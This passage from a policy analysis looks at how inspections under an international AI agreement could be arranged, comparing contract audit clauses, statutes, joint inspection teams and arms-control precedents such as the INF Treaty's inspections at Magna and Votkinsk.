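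A joint team might also avoid a constitutional problem. Under the Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal power must be properly appointed US officers. The Federalist Society describes an argument that international inspections under the biological weapons treaty would violate this rule. The objection would be weaker if an American official led the inspection and only that official made legally binding demands. Some searches would still face constitutional objections. Koplow (1988), in *Arms Control Inspection*, argued that some verification methods would require a warrant and that the Constitution ruled out others entirely.

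Joint inspection needs the most political agreement of the three approaches, because each government has to admit the other's inspectors. It also fails if the host government chooses the sites and leaves out the relevant one. This was not a serious risk at Magna, because the treaty named the plant. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to find the relevant data centers before they could list them.

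### Coverage and permanence

An international agreement has to cover every developer for as long as it lasts, but a contract clause covers only developers with government contracts, and only while the clause is in force. A statute would fix only some of the weaknesses of relying on contracts.

| Weakness of a clause | Would a statute cure it? |
|---|---|
| It binds only firms that sell to the government | Yes, if the statute covered every American developer above a computing threshold |
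| Access ends with the contract and its retention period | Yes, if the statute set its own periods for inspections and records |
| A later administration can drop the clause | Partly; a president could not repeal the statute alone, but could neglect to enforce it |
| Officials can exclude sites for national security reasons | Only if Congress or the agreement limited the exclusions |
| It does not bind the governments of countries that host data centers | No; the United States would need their consent |

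The first two weaknesses are worse together, because a developer could finish its contract, decline to renew it, and then begin a forbidden training run. Suppose an agreement allowed inspections for 13 years from 2027, as the INF Treaty did from 1988. If a developer received its final payment at the end of 2028, the usual three-year right to see its records would end in 2031, about nine years before the inspections ended. Even during those three years, the records would not cover training that began after the contract ended.

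A president can also change contract terms quickly, as the revocation of Executive Order 11246 showed. The chemical weapons statute has been harder to undo and is still in force after 28 years. A treaty can also survive large political changes. American escorts still accompanied Russian inspectors at Magna after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. But a statute can't preserve an agreement if one of the governments decides to leave it.

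Data centers abroad need their own arrangements. Some of the American missiles that the INF Treaty banned were in Western Europe, so the United States made a separate agreement with the host countries, which took on only the obligations they had specifically agreed to. The negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty had a related problem with sites in countries outside the treaty. According to a Federation of American Scientists page, the negotiators generally understood that the duty to help inspectors get access covered government facilities such as military bases, but not private companies' property.

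In a contract, the developer could promise to open its foreign data centers to inspectors and to put the same promise in its leases. This would remove the developer's own objection to a visit, but the host country could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

### Public contracts in Britain and the European Union

Governments elsewhere also write audit rights into their contracts. The British government's Model Services Contract, a template for large service contracts, lets the customer audit charges and performance and visit sites the supplier uses for the work. In the European Union, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI. The version for high-risk systems includes audits of the supplier's compliance, but public bodies don't have to use it. Companies paid from the EU's own budget must give the EU's auditors and anti-fraud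 investigators access.

These rights are similar to the American ones and have much the same limits. They cover the purchase, the service or the public money, and don't appear to give a buyer general access to a developer's other training runs. They also don't provide for inspectors from an international AI body.

Britain or the EU could still negotiate a stronger clause with an American developer, and other countries might trust findings from British or EU inspectors more than findings from Washington alone. The developer would have to agree, and American export controls or classification rules might stop it from showing foreign officials some of the evidence. Britain and the EU are also much smaller customers for AI than the Pentagon hopes to be, so they would probably have to bargain together.

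An agreement with China would need matching access to Chinese developers, most of which sell nothing to the US government and have no reason to accept its contract clauses. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors at Magna and Votkinsk because each got to send its own. The United States could offer access to American data centers in a similar exchange, and contracts might help it deliver that access, but only China could grant access to data centers on its territory.
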